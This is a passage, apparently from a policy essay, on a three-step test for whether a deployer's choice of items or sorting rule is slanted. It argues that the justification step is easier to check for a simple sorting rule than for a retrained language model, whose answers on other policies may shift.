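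The second step may also become a formality, since a company can usually find a respectable reason for choosing six items, such as brevity, recency or relevance. The third step makes such reasons less useful, because the deployer has to explain why a less slanted method would not serve the same end. That step works better for a sorting rule than for a language model. Anyone can check the effect of changing the rule from "newest first" to "newest on each side", but a developer that retrains a model to be more balanced on one policy may change its answers on others, and would have to test those as well.
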